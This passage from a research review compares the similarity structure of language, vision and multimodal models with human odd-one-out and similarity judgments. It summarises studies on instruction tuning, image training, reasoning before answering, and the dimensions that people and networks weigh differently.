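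Even when models answer well, the similarities implied by their answers can differ a good deal from those in their vectors. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a noun and 16 candidate nouns, and the model picked the two candidates most related to the first noun. They repeated this 313 times per noun, with different candidates each time, to cover all 4,999 other nouns in the vocabulary. They treated two nouns as similar if the model had picked similar words for both.

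The similarities based on a model's choices correlated with those between its own vectors at 0.43, averaged over all layers and four ways of presenting the words. They correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with the average vector similarities of the other seven models. When the models freely listed associations instead of choosing from candidates, the correlation was only 0.18. Some layers had higher correlations than the average, but a model's answers clearly don't directly reproduce the distances between its vectors.

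Models therefore get better at answering as they get larger, at least up to a few billion parameters. We don't yet know whether their representations also become more human-like, because the main evidence that they don't comes from unfitted cosine similarities in fairly small models.

### What does instruction tuning change?

Instruction tuning may have a large effect simply because it makes models' answers more consistent. Without it, models only continue a text, so they may answer a question inconsistently even if their vectors contain the relevant information. Inconsistent answers make the fitted points noisy, which lowers R². Three models that appear in both papers allow a rough check of this explanation.

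| Model | Answers (R²), base → tuned | Vectors (share matching majority), base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.126 → 0.321 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.178 → 0.440 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.104 → 0.459 | 0.66 → 0.79 |

The scores for answers and for vectors come from different words and use different scales, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, instruction tuning multiplied the R² of the Gemma models' answers by about 2.5, while the scores of their vectors changed by two to five points. This suggests that much of the benefit of instruction tuning is in how the models answer.

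The rise in Qwen's vectors looks more like a change in concepts. Linhardt and colleagues found gains of 10 to 20 points in the Qwen-2.5 and Minitron families and concluded that tuning brought the models' vectors closer to human similarity judgments. But they gave the base models only the word, after a start marker if the model needed one, and gave the tuned models the word inside their usual chat format. The text before a word affects its vector, so the format may account for some of the gain. Giving the base models the same surrounding text would help separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the format.

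Studdiford and colleagues report that instruction tuning also moved objects from the same category closer together and different categories further apart. They estimated the objects' positions from the models' answers, so more consistent answering could produce the same pattern.

They also scored a few models after successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a mathematics problem.

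| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |

If tuning only taught models to answer properly, most of the gain should come at the first stage. It did for the OLMo models, but Instella gained more from DPO than from SFT. The last stage barely changed the larger OLMo model and reversed much of the smaller one's gain. The paper also lists a Llama series, but the full ranking gives its supposed base score of 0.358 to Tulu 3, a version of Llama that had already gone through all three stages. That series therefore can't show the effect of tuning.

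Instruction tuning makes a model's concepts easier to measure by asking it questions. It may also change the concepts somewhat, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the effect of 0.13 in the regression.

### Language models that also learned from images

Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images, considered by itself, made no detectable difference to language models' scores for agreement with people. In the joint regression, image training was associated with a score 0.102 lower, and the researchers suggest that current multimodal training may even reduce agreement.

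This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.052 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.20 to almost exactly zero. The collection contained few multimodal models, as the researchers acknowledge, and the test used only the names of objects. In one pair of related models, the multimodal model also scored lower, with 0.400 for Phi-3.5-vision and 0.457 for the text-only Phi-3.5-mini.

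### Stronger models and reasoning models

More capable models also tend to agree with people more, but the strength of the relationship depends on which capability is measured. Studdiford and colleagues compared R² with scores on standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of difficult tasks), 0.71 for MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 0.68 for IFEval (a test of following instructions). It was only 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories.

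BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval had a correlation of only 0.44, so they seem to measure partly different abilities. If all these correlations held for the same set of models, the two benchmarks together would account for about 70 percent of the variation in agreement, compared with 55 percent for BIG-Bench Hard alone. Both general ability and the ability to follow instructions appear to contribute to agreement.

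The trend does not hold for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the comparison. This closed OpenAI model scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard but had a lower R² than some open models with much weaker benchmark results. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, agreed with people notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. Its score doesn't depend on answering a prompt. A model evidently doesn't need to be large or generally intelligent to capture much of how people group these 128 objects.

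GPT-5.4's agreement with people may have been limited because people judged photographs, while the model was given only names. The variety of the objects is an unlikely explanation, since *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 predicted people's choices very well for triplets of randomly chosen words, and less well for triplets of very similar things.

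Two papers from 2026 also found that size helped little on related tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, ground the meaning of words. Larger and generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people. For abstract words, even the best models correlated with people at only about 0.33, while people correlated with one another at about 0.91.

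Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm and slang. Models' ratings were close to people's, but the patterns of similarity behind them matched less well, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. These patterns hardly changed across Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, but the three models belong to different generations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

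Reasoning models can even become less like people as they improve. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people answered questions about cause and effect and got 71 percent right on average. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, but their responses matched people's less well than other models' did. When a task has correct answers, a model that stops making mistakes also stops making the mistakes people make. Similarity judgments have no correct answers, so a more accurate model need not match people less well on them. The distilled DeepSeek model's score of 0.80 shows that a reasoning model can come close to the average person on word triplets.

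## Does learning from images as well as text bring models closer to people?

Multimodal language models often match people's judgments of photographs better than text-only models do. But the models in most comparisons also differ in maker, size and input. When researchers compared language models with versions of the same models trained on images, the similarities between concepts hardly changed.

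### GPT-3.5 and Gemini on the human triplets

In the largest test, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Du and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Each model made about 4.7 million choices. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions instead of photographs. Gemini received instructions much like those the human participants had read.

The researchers fitted a separate SPoSE embedding to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions, the same number as in the human embedding. The table shows how well each embedding describes the choices it came from.

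| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for own choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarities, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Gemini's 63.4 percent measures how well Gemini's embedding predicts Gemini's own choices, so its closeness to the 64.1 percent for people doesn't show that Gemini and people choose alike. A model that grouped objects by colour alone could be just as predictable and still disagree with people most of the time.

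The noise ceilings are surprisingly low. The researchers set both models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.01, which should make a model give the same answer almost every time. Yet when they asked about the same triplet 14 to 25 times, GPT-3.5 gave its most common answer only about 65 percent of the time, so its answers varied about as much as answers from different people do.

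### How closely the two models matched people

To compare models with people, Du and colleagues used the answers to every possible triplet of 48 objects. They built a similarity matrix for each model and correlated it with the human one. Because noisy answers lower a correlation, they divided the result by a measure of how reliable the two matrices were:

corrected r = r(model, people) / √(reliability of model × reliability of people)

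Reliability here is the correlation between two matrices, each built from half of the same set of answers. If the raw correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.71.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini agreed with people more than the vision-only models and CLIP did. Part of this lead may come from how the models were tested. The researchers used unfitted cosine similarities to score models that can't answer questions, which put CLIP at a disadvantage.

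Gemini's dimensions were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 31 of GPT-3.5's 66. With a threshold of 0.2, people and the two models had 38 dimensions in common. These thresholds are lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance, and at 0.2 they share 4 percent.

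The dimensions shared by people and the models include animals, food, electronics and transport. The clearest difference is in colour. Seven human dimensions are named for a colour alone: white, red, black, green, yellow, orange and sand. GPT-3.5 has no colour dimension, and Gemini has only two, one for colourful things and one for green plants. People also have dimensions for tubular, spherical and elliptical things. Gemini captures some shapes and textures, such as roundness and graininess, while GPT-3.5 divides familiar categories more finely, separating livestock from wild animals and hot drinks from frozen treats.

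GPT-3.5 unsurprisingly lacks colours, since it never received the photographs, but Gemini received them and still made little use of colour.

On one test, the text-only model GPT-3.5 scored higher than the multimodal model Gemini. The researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to one of 18 categories by finding the category whose average vector lay closest. This gave the correct category for 87.1 percent of objects with the human embedding, 83.4 percent with GPT-3.5's and 78.3 percent with Gemini's. GPT-3.5 had received definitions, which often name an object's category, so its higher score may reflect the input.

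### The comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues also tested the three embeddings against the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans from people looking at photographs. These photographs are not from THINGS, so they have no values on the 66 dimensions. The researchers estimated the values from CLIP's vectors, using regressions trained on the THINGS objects separately for the human, GPT-3.5 and Gemini dimensions. They then used these estimates to compute the similarities between about 1,000 of the photographs, and correlated them with the similarities between activity patterns in small patches of the brain.

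Gemini's dimensions reached about 85 percent of the human dimensions' score, and GPT-3.5's about 60 percent. In brain areas that respond strongly to bodies, faces and places, the human and Gemini dimensions did better than GPT-3.5's and better than a reduced version of CLIP. The gap almost closed when the researchers predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of the dimensions, fitting the weights much as a linear probe does. GPT-3.5 then reached about 90 percent of the human score, and Gemini nearly all of it.

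The result is harder to interpret because neither GPT-3.5 nor Gemini processed the photographs that people saw in the scanner, and the values for all three embeddings came from CLIP's vectors. It suggests that Gemini's choices pick out properties that matter in the brain's response to pictures, but it doesn't measure anything inside Gemini.

### Answers and vectors give different results

Du and colleagues could compare both the answers and the internal vectors of two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the human similarity matrix. Qwen2-VL-7B takes images as well as text, while Llama 3.1 8B takes only text.

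| Model | Input | Answers | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | photographs | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | descriptions | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The multimodal model is much closer to people in its answers but slightly further away in its vectors. However, Llama's vectors come from the last layer of the whole language model, while Qwen's come from its vision branch, a network of about 600 million parameters that processes the image before the language model does. Comparing 0.70 with 0.42 therefore compares a whole model with one component. The rise could come from the language model's knowledge about the pictured objects, its ability to compare three pictures at once, or both.

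### Why two models cannot isolate the effect of images

Gemini matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, but this doesn't show that learning from images was the cause, because the models differ in other ways. Google made Gemini and OpenAI made GPT-3.5, and the two learned from different text. They may also differ in size, which neither company has disclosed. The questions given to each model were also worded differently.

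Even if the two models had been identical apart from images, the experiment would have changed two things at once, because Gemini had learned from images and was also given the photographs when it answered. Du and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agrees with people more when the descriptions it is given cover the colours and textures in each photograph. So at least part of the difference seems to come from the input rather than the training. Ogg and Wolmetz's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4-Vision had the same weakness.

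### From guessing to beating the best vision encoder

Some newer multimodal models appear to be guessing, while the best agree with people more closely than any unmodified vision encoder (a model that turns a picture into a vector). Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on the same 500 THINGS triplets in August 2026.

| Group | Models | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoders, including CLIP | 15 | 29.6% | 41.6% | 49.8% |
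| Small open multimodal models | 7 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 38.6% |
| Closed multimodal models | 23 | 31.2% | 47.6% | 56.2% |

None of the seven open models, with 256 million to 8 billion parameters, beat the 39 percent that a model can score by always giving the same number. Ten of the 23 closed models, all from OpenAI or Google, beat CLIP, the best encoder. GPT-5.5 scored highest. Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 48.8 percent.

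With 500 triplets, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so most of the ten models can't be individually distinguished from CLIP. Athreya and Malladi base their argument on the group as a whole, and the medians support it. Still, more than half of the closed models scored below CLIP, which is far smaller and wasn't trained on these human choices.

The data can't establish whether multimodal models need to be large to judge similarity as people do, because the makers of the closed models don't disclose their sizes, and the closed models are also mostly newer than the open ones. Within the GPT-5 family, scores did not rise with the size suggested by the product names. GPT-5-Nano scored 54.6 percent, GPT-5-Mini 52.6 and GPT-5 53.1.

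The open models failed partly because they had trouble answering this particular question. LLaVA-1.5 takes its visual input from a version of CLIP, yet it scored 32.2 percent, about what guessing would give, so little of what CLIP passed on about the three objects reached its answer. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31.7 percent, although its answers in the experiment by Du and colleagues correlated with human similarities at 0.70, which it could not have achieved by guessing. The prompt in one experiment asked only for a number, while the prompt in the other also asked the model to say where the chosen object was and explain its choice.

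### Reasoning before answering

A larger experiment confirms that how a model answers matters a great deal. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*, gave three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, 453,642 triplets that people had judged. Each model answered either immediately or after thinking step by step. The last column shows accuracy after extra training on human choices.

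| Model | Immediate answer | Step by step | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Reasoning before answering raised agreement by 12 to 18 points. Size made much less difference. The largest model scored lowest when answering immediately and only two points above the smallest when it could reason. It is a mixture of experts that uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each word, so it does less computation than its size suggests. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 56.6 percent with step-by-step answers on a sixth of the triplets, slightly more than the largest Qwen3-VL model scored on all of them.

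This may help explain some odd results among the closed models. Athreya and Malladi found that GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 percent and GPT-5.4-Pro scored 53.8 percent. The Pro version spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, although the two may differ in other ways.

The extra training aimed to teach the models why people choose as they do. For each triplet, E and colleagues removed one of the 66 human dimensions at a time from the SPoSE embedding and calculated how far the probability of the human choice moved:

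Δ = |p(with all dimensions) − p(without dimension d)|

They took the dimension with the largest Δ as the reason for the choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, such as "two of the objects are metallic", and they trained Qwen to produce the explanation followed by the human answer. The participants never gave reasons, so these are inferences from a statistical model.

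Naming the key dimension in the prompt made agreement with people worse. The smallest model's agreement fell from 53.4 to 49.0 percent when the researchers told it to reason only about that dimension. Knowing that metal matters isn't enough to determine which of three partly metallic objects is the odd one out, and the instruction may have kept the model from using other information.

Even after the extra training, the Qwen3-VL models scored below the best vision models, which had reached about 61 percent with a linear probe. The two groups were tested on different triplets, so a gap of a few points could be misleading. But these results show no sign that adding a language model with billions of parameters raises agreement with people above the earlier plateau.

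### Judging how similar two rocks look

Multimodal models did better than vision encoders at judging fine differences in appearance. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used photographs of 360 rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. Multimodal models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from one to nine, as people had done in earlier research. For CLIP and image classifiers, the researchers instead computed distances between vectors.

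When results were averaged by type of rock, the multimodal models' ratings correlated most strongly with people's. CLIP's distances came second and the classifiers' distances third. Larger models usually agreed with people more. The multimodal models ranged from 3 billion to 109 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

The researchers then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model, so that similar rocks lay close together, and rotated each space to fit the human one. The table gives the correlations between each model's dimensions and the human ones. The last column is the average correlation across all dimensions except hue, which runs from red to green.

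| Model | All eight dimensions | Hue | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| CLIP (EVA02-E) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

Hue accounts for much of the multimodal models' lead over CLIP. On the other seven dimensions, which include lightness, grain size and shininess, CLIP did slightly better than Gemma and not much worse than Qwen. GPT-4o's low score on hue is partly due to the limit of eight dimensions. With ten, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.80.

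As a further test, Sanders and colleagues used each space to predict how people who had learned ten types of rock would classify 120 photographs. They used a standard psychological model, in which people compare a new rock with the examples they remember. The probability of choosing a type is proportional to

[Σ exp(−c × distance)]^γ

The sum runs over the remembered examples of that type. The values of c and γ are fitted to people's choices, as is a third number that allows for random guesses. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5 percent of the variance in people's classifications, compared with 83.5 percent for the space built from human similarity ratings and 72.9 percent for CLIP's.

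Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human space is very noisy, while GPT-4o rated every pair consistently. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o's judgments are more human than people's own. Sanders and colleagues also suggest that the model's ratings are like a less noisy version of human ones. When they added five more rated properties and let the dimensions have different weights, the two spaces did almost equally well, at 92.8 and 92.1 percent.

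The ranking can't show what multimodal training contributes, because the models did different tasks. The multimodal models processed both rocks together, so the features they compared could depend on the pair, whereas CLIP and the classifiers turned each rock into a vector separately. The multimodal models were also far larger.

### Why text alone gets so far

Text-only models can agree with people about pictures because people's descriptions preserve much of what makes scenes similar. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged 100 photographs of everyday scenes on a screen by similarity. In a separate session at least a week earlier or later, they arranged one-sentence captions of the same scenes.

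Averaged across participants, the similarities between pictures and those between captions correlated at 0.781. The two also overlapped in the participants' first sessions, before anyone had seen both sets, so memory of the pictures doesn't explain the result. The average correlation between one person's picture arrangement and another person's caption arrangement was only 0.161. Individual arrangements are noisy and personal, and averaging removes much of that variation. The odd-one-out data are also pooled across people, so a model that learns from text has a good chance of matching them.

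Similarities between captions predicted brain activity in people looking at the pictures almost as well as similarities between the pictures did. The highest correlations were 0.353 for captions and 0.363 for pictures.

Simkova and colleagues also compared two kinds of vision network that had the same architecture, training pictures and random starting points. One kind learned to predict category labels, and the other learned to predict a language model's vector for each picture's caption. From the fourth layer on, the caption-trained networks better matched people's arrangements of both pictures and captions. They also matched the picture arrangements better than the language model's own vectors did. Language therefore seems to be a good training target for vision networks, and the pictures seem to add information that the captions leave out.

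Vision and language models agree only in part. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested whether models' vectors contain analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" or "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 45 percent for vision models. Many of these relations are facts that a photograph can't show, so vision models had little chance to learn them. CLIP's text encoders did worst among the text models, while its image encoders did best among the vision models. Training CLIP to match pictures with captions may make its two kinds of encoder more alike.

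A benchmark released in November 2026 points to the same drawback for words. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more similar. They checked whether 12 embedding models, which turn words or pictures into vectors, gave the higher cosine similarity to the pair people chose. Random guessing would pick the same pair half the time.

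The seven text-only models matched people on 57 to 69 percent of comparisons. The five multimodal models, all versions of CLIP or SigLIP, matched people on 52 to 57 percent. These figures aren't comparable, because the text-only models judged only words, while the multimodal models also judged pictures and mixtures of the two. On words alone, the multimodal models scored lower than they did overall, and some fell below 50 percent. They did best on pairs of pictures, at 59 to 64 percent.

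The benchmark is too small and noisy to rank individual models. It has only 100 different comparisons between pairs of words. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed 52.8 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Noise may also explain the multimodal models' low scores on mixtures of words and pictures. Those comparisons received fewer than 1.5 human answers each on average, compared with about nine for words and ten for pictures, so the "majority" answer often came from one person.

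### The same model with and without images

The cleanest way to find out what images contribute is to vary only whether a model receives them. Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* by giving models the dialogue from 100 six-second film clips with or without the video. One group of participants watched the clips with sound, and another heard only the audio. They asked how well each clip predicted a particular upcoming word.

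Adding the video brought all three models closer to people. FLAVA, which uses the same weights with and without images, went from 28 to 72 percent of the highest correlation the researchers thought possible. GPT-4 rose from 41 to 68 percent, and LLaMA-7B from 21 to 27. FLAVA was by far the smallest model but scored highest with video, so size did not determine the ranking, although comparing three such different models can't rule out an effect of size. The task was to predict words, not to judge similarity. The experiment shows the value of seeing the scene while making a prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from images, because FLAVA had learned from them in both conditions.

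To test the effect of learning from images, researchers need a language model and a version of it that was later trained on them. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) gave only text to both models in seven such pairs. They computed the similarities between concepts from the vectors that each model uses to choose its next word. They then compared these similarities between the two models in each pair, and with distances in WordNet.

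| Text-only model | Version trained on images | Correlation between the two | With WordNet, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.99 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Mistral v0.2 Instruct | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.99 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Qwen2.5-VL Instruct | 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.99 | 0.41 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct | 0.99 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
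| Qwen2 Instruct | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.99 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2 | Molmo-D | 0.96 | 0.39 → 0.38 |

Image training left the similarities almost unchanged and brought none of the models closer to WordNet. When the researchers asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal, the text-only and image-trained models in most pairs also did about equally well.

Yet image training did help the models use this knowledge. In a harder test, the models read a description of a scene that mentioned, say, a dog, and were asked whether the scene contained any mammals. They got credit only if they also correctly answered four questions with wrong categories in place of "mammals". In every pair but LLaVA-1.5's, six of the seven, the version trained on images did better, although the whole test was in words.

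Qin and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing the two Qwen2.5 models. In the version trained on images, the similarity of "dog" and "mammal" within the question better predicted whether the model would answer correctly. This version also did better on categories whose members look alike, such as equines, a relationship that was much weaker in the text-only version. The researchers measured visual similarity using photographs from THINGS. But the image-trained models had also received more training overall, including on questions and answers, so images may not explain the whole difference.

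These results fit the pattern among language models, whose answers improve more readily than their vectors. They also make it less surprising that Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from image training when they gave models only the names of objects. But experts drew up the WordNet hierarchy, and a dog's place in it doesn't show whether people would pair the dog with a cat or with a leash. Testing the same seven pairs of models on the THINGS triplets, presented as words, would directly measure the effect of image training on human-like similarity. Giving the image-trained versions the photographs as well would show how much seeing the objects contributes.

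## Which properties of objects do people and models weigh differently?

Vision models tend to give more weight to how objects look, while people give more to what the objects are and what they are for. An overall similarity score can't show this difference, because it measures how far a model and people agree but not why. In their 2026 paper on splitting up similarity matrices, Mahner and colleagues give the example of a dog being more similar to a cow than to a car, which could be because dogs and cows are both animals, are both natural, or have a similar size or shape.

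Properties that matter for only a few objects are especially easy to miss, as with the royal and sports-related objects that Muttenthaler and colleagues found older vision models capture poorly. In simulations, Mahner and colleagues built noisy similarity matrices from properties they had chosen. RSA often failed to detect properties that contributed little to the whole matrix, but splitting the matrix into dimensions first made them much easier to find.

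### How different weights change a choice

Given a coin, a banknote and a button, a person who judges by use would pair the coin with the banknote, because both are money. A model that judges by appearance would pair the coin with the button, because both are small and round. The two can disagree even if they describe each object with the same two numbers, one for use as money and one for roundness.

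| | Money | Round |
|---|---|---|
| coin | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| banknote | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| button | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose that the similarity of two objects is a weighted version of the dot product:

S(i,j) = w₁ × money(i) × money(j) + w₂ × round(i) × round(j)

The person's weights are 3 for money and 1 for roundness, and the model's are the reverse. The softmax then gives these probabilities for each pair.

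| Pair | Person: similarity | Person: probability | Model: similarity | Model: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin, banknote | 2.25 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| coin, button | 0.96 | 0.19 | 2.24 | 0.70 |
| banknote, button | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The person picks the button as the odd one out, and the model picks the banknote. Changing how much weight the model gives to roundness and money is enough to flip its choice, which happens when the weight for roundness drops below about 1.02 times the weight for money. A linear probe can make this kind of correction.

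A person and a model can weigh properties differently and still make the same choice. If a bus token (0.7 for money, 0.9 for roundness) replaces the banknote and a towel (zero for both) replaces the button, both the person and the model pick the towel as the odd one out. The probability of pairing the coin with the token is 0.86 for the person and 0.91 for the model.

We can find out what drives each choice by removing one dimension at a time. For the person, removing money lowers the probability to 0.53, while removing roundness lowers it only to 0.73. For the model, removing roundness lowers it to 0.47, while removing money lowers it only to 0.85. Odd-one-out accuracy counts this triplet as a match, although the person relied mainly on use and the model on shape.

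### Treating a network like a participant

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences by analysing a network's choices in the same way as people's. They mainly studied VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet. They gave it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object, and recorded the 4,096 numbers its second-to-last layer computed for each photograph. They then drew 20 million random triplets and, in each, took the two photographs whose numbers had the largest dot product as the network's choice of most similar pair.

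The researchers fitted one VICE embedding to these choices and another to the 4.7 million human choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's embedding captured 84 percent of the variation in the network's similarities. The human embedding captured 83 percent of the variation in people's similarities, measured on the 48 objects with complete data. A poor fit in either embedding is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the two.

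Two experts from the laboratory looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether the pictures shared a meaning, such as food or technology, or a look, such as being round, green or stringy. They could also call the dimension a mixture, such as green and organic, or unclear. They agreed 82 percent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

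People relied mainly on semantic dimensions, and few of their dimensions were mixed. VGG-16 gave much more weight to visual and mixed dimensions than people did. Only five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the network's 70 were unclear, so unclear dimensions can't explain the difference.

In the preprint of the same paper, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) report a similar visual bias in four other networks, including CLIP. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained with captions and on a larger dataset than the others, and this suggests that one or both of these differences may help. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers. The main comparison used the second-to-last layer, where the bias was weakest and the network was most like people.

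The instructions could have produced the difference, because the human participants had been told to focus on the object. To check, the researchers collected new answers to 300 triplets from two groups, one told to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. Choices agreed about as well between the two groups (0.872) as within the object group (0.874), so the instruction probably had little effect.

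The researchers also tested the experts' labels of dimensions as semantic or visual. They predicted each dimension from vectors for the objects' names, taken from a model trained only on text. These vectors should predict a dimension better if it reflects meaning than if it reflects appearance. For the human dimensions, this method separated semantic from visual ones with up to 90 percent accuracy. This result supports the labels, but the test left out mixed dimensions, which are an important part of the difference between people and networks.

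### Similar dimensions can cover different things

The researchers matched each human dimension to the network dimension whose values correlated with it most strongly. They did this both with and without letting several human dimensions share a match. The best match had a correlation of 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. The overall RSA correlation was 0.55, and it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95 percent of it, so the agreement didn't come from just a few good matches.

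Even the well-matched dimensions covered partly different objects. The network's animal dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for some cages, mesh and non-animal natural objects. Its string dimension included things that are not like string, perhaps because they are thin and curved. These mismatches are harder to fix than the one in the coin example, because giving the animal dimension more weight would also give more weight to the cages.

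Standard tests of what a network has learned did not reveal this problem. The researchers first fitted a regression that predicts the values on all 70 dimensions from the network's response to any picture. They then used it in three ways:

- Heat maps marked the parts of a picture that most affected a dimension. These were usually the parts that the dimension's label would suggest.
- An image generator produced new pictures with the highest possible value on a dimension. These also fitted the labels.
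- The researchers edited one property of a picture at a time. They changed a white toilet to black, made bottles more curved, and replaced the background behind a manhole. The dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected.

The network's dimensions looked much like human ones in all three tests, but a dimension whose strongest examples are all animals can still miss other animals or respond to mesh. The researchers found these errors only by looking for pictures that scored high on the human dimension and low on the network's, or the reverse.

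### The same choice for different reasons

The researchers also asked whether the visual bias affects actual choices. For each of ten million triplets, they removed dimensions one at a time to find the most relevant one, as in the example of the coin and the token.

Semantic dimensions were the most relevant for people, by an even wider margin than in the embedding as a whole. Visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16, though some human choices also depended on visual dimensions. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same odd one out based on very different dimensions.

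These reasons are again inferred, not reported by participants. They also describe all participants pooled together, so we can't tell from them whether some individuals rely on appearance as heavily as the network does.

### The dimensions that vision models share

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions of neural networks and found some that recur across architectures and training tasks. These shared dimensions captured both simple image statistics and meaning, so the visual bias may be compatible with the finding that vision models converge on recognisable concepts.

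For each of the 162 models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, the researchers computed the similarities between 22,248 THINGS photographs. They then fitted a set of 50 non-negative numbers to each photograph, so that the dot products between the photographs' sets matched these similarities as closely as possible.

To compare two models, an algorithm pairs each of the 50 dimensions in one with a different dimension in the other, so that the total agreement is as high as possible. The agreement of a pair is the squared cosine between their values across all the photographs. Because the values can't be negative, even unrelated dimensions overlap somewhat. The researchers therefore shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and found the value a that only 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected agreement is

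(cos² − a) / (1 − a)

with negative results set to zero. If two dimensions have a cosine of 0.8 and a is 0.10, the result is (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.60. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement with its partners in the other 161 models.

The dimensions' universality across models ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Even the most universal ones were not close to identical, though their agreement was far above chance. For comparison, repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at only about 0.84.

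The researchers then split each model's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 most specific to that model, and used each half to predict human choices.

| Dimensions used | Average odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 43.8% |
| 25 most universal | 42% |
| 25 most model-specific | 37% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

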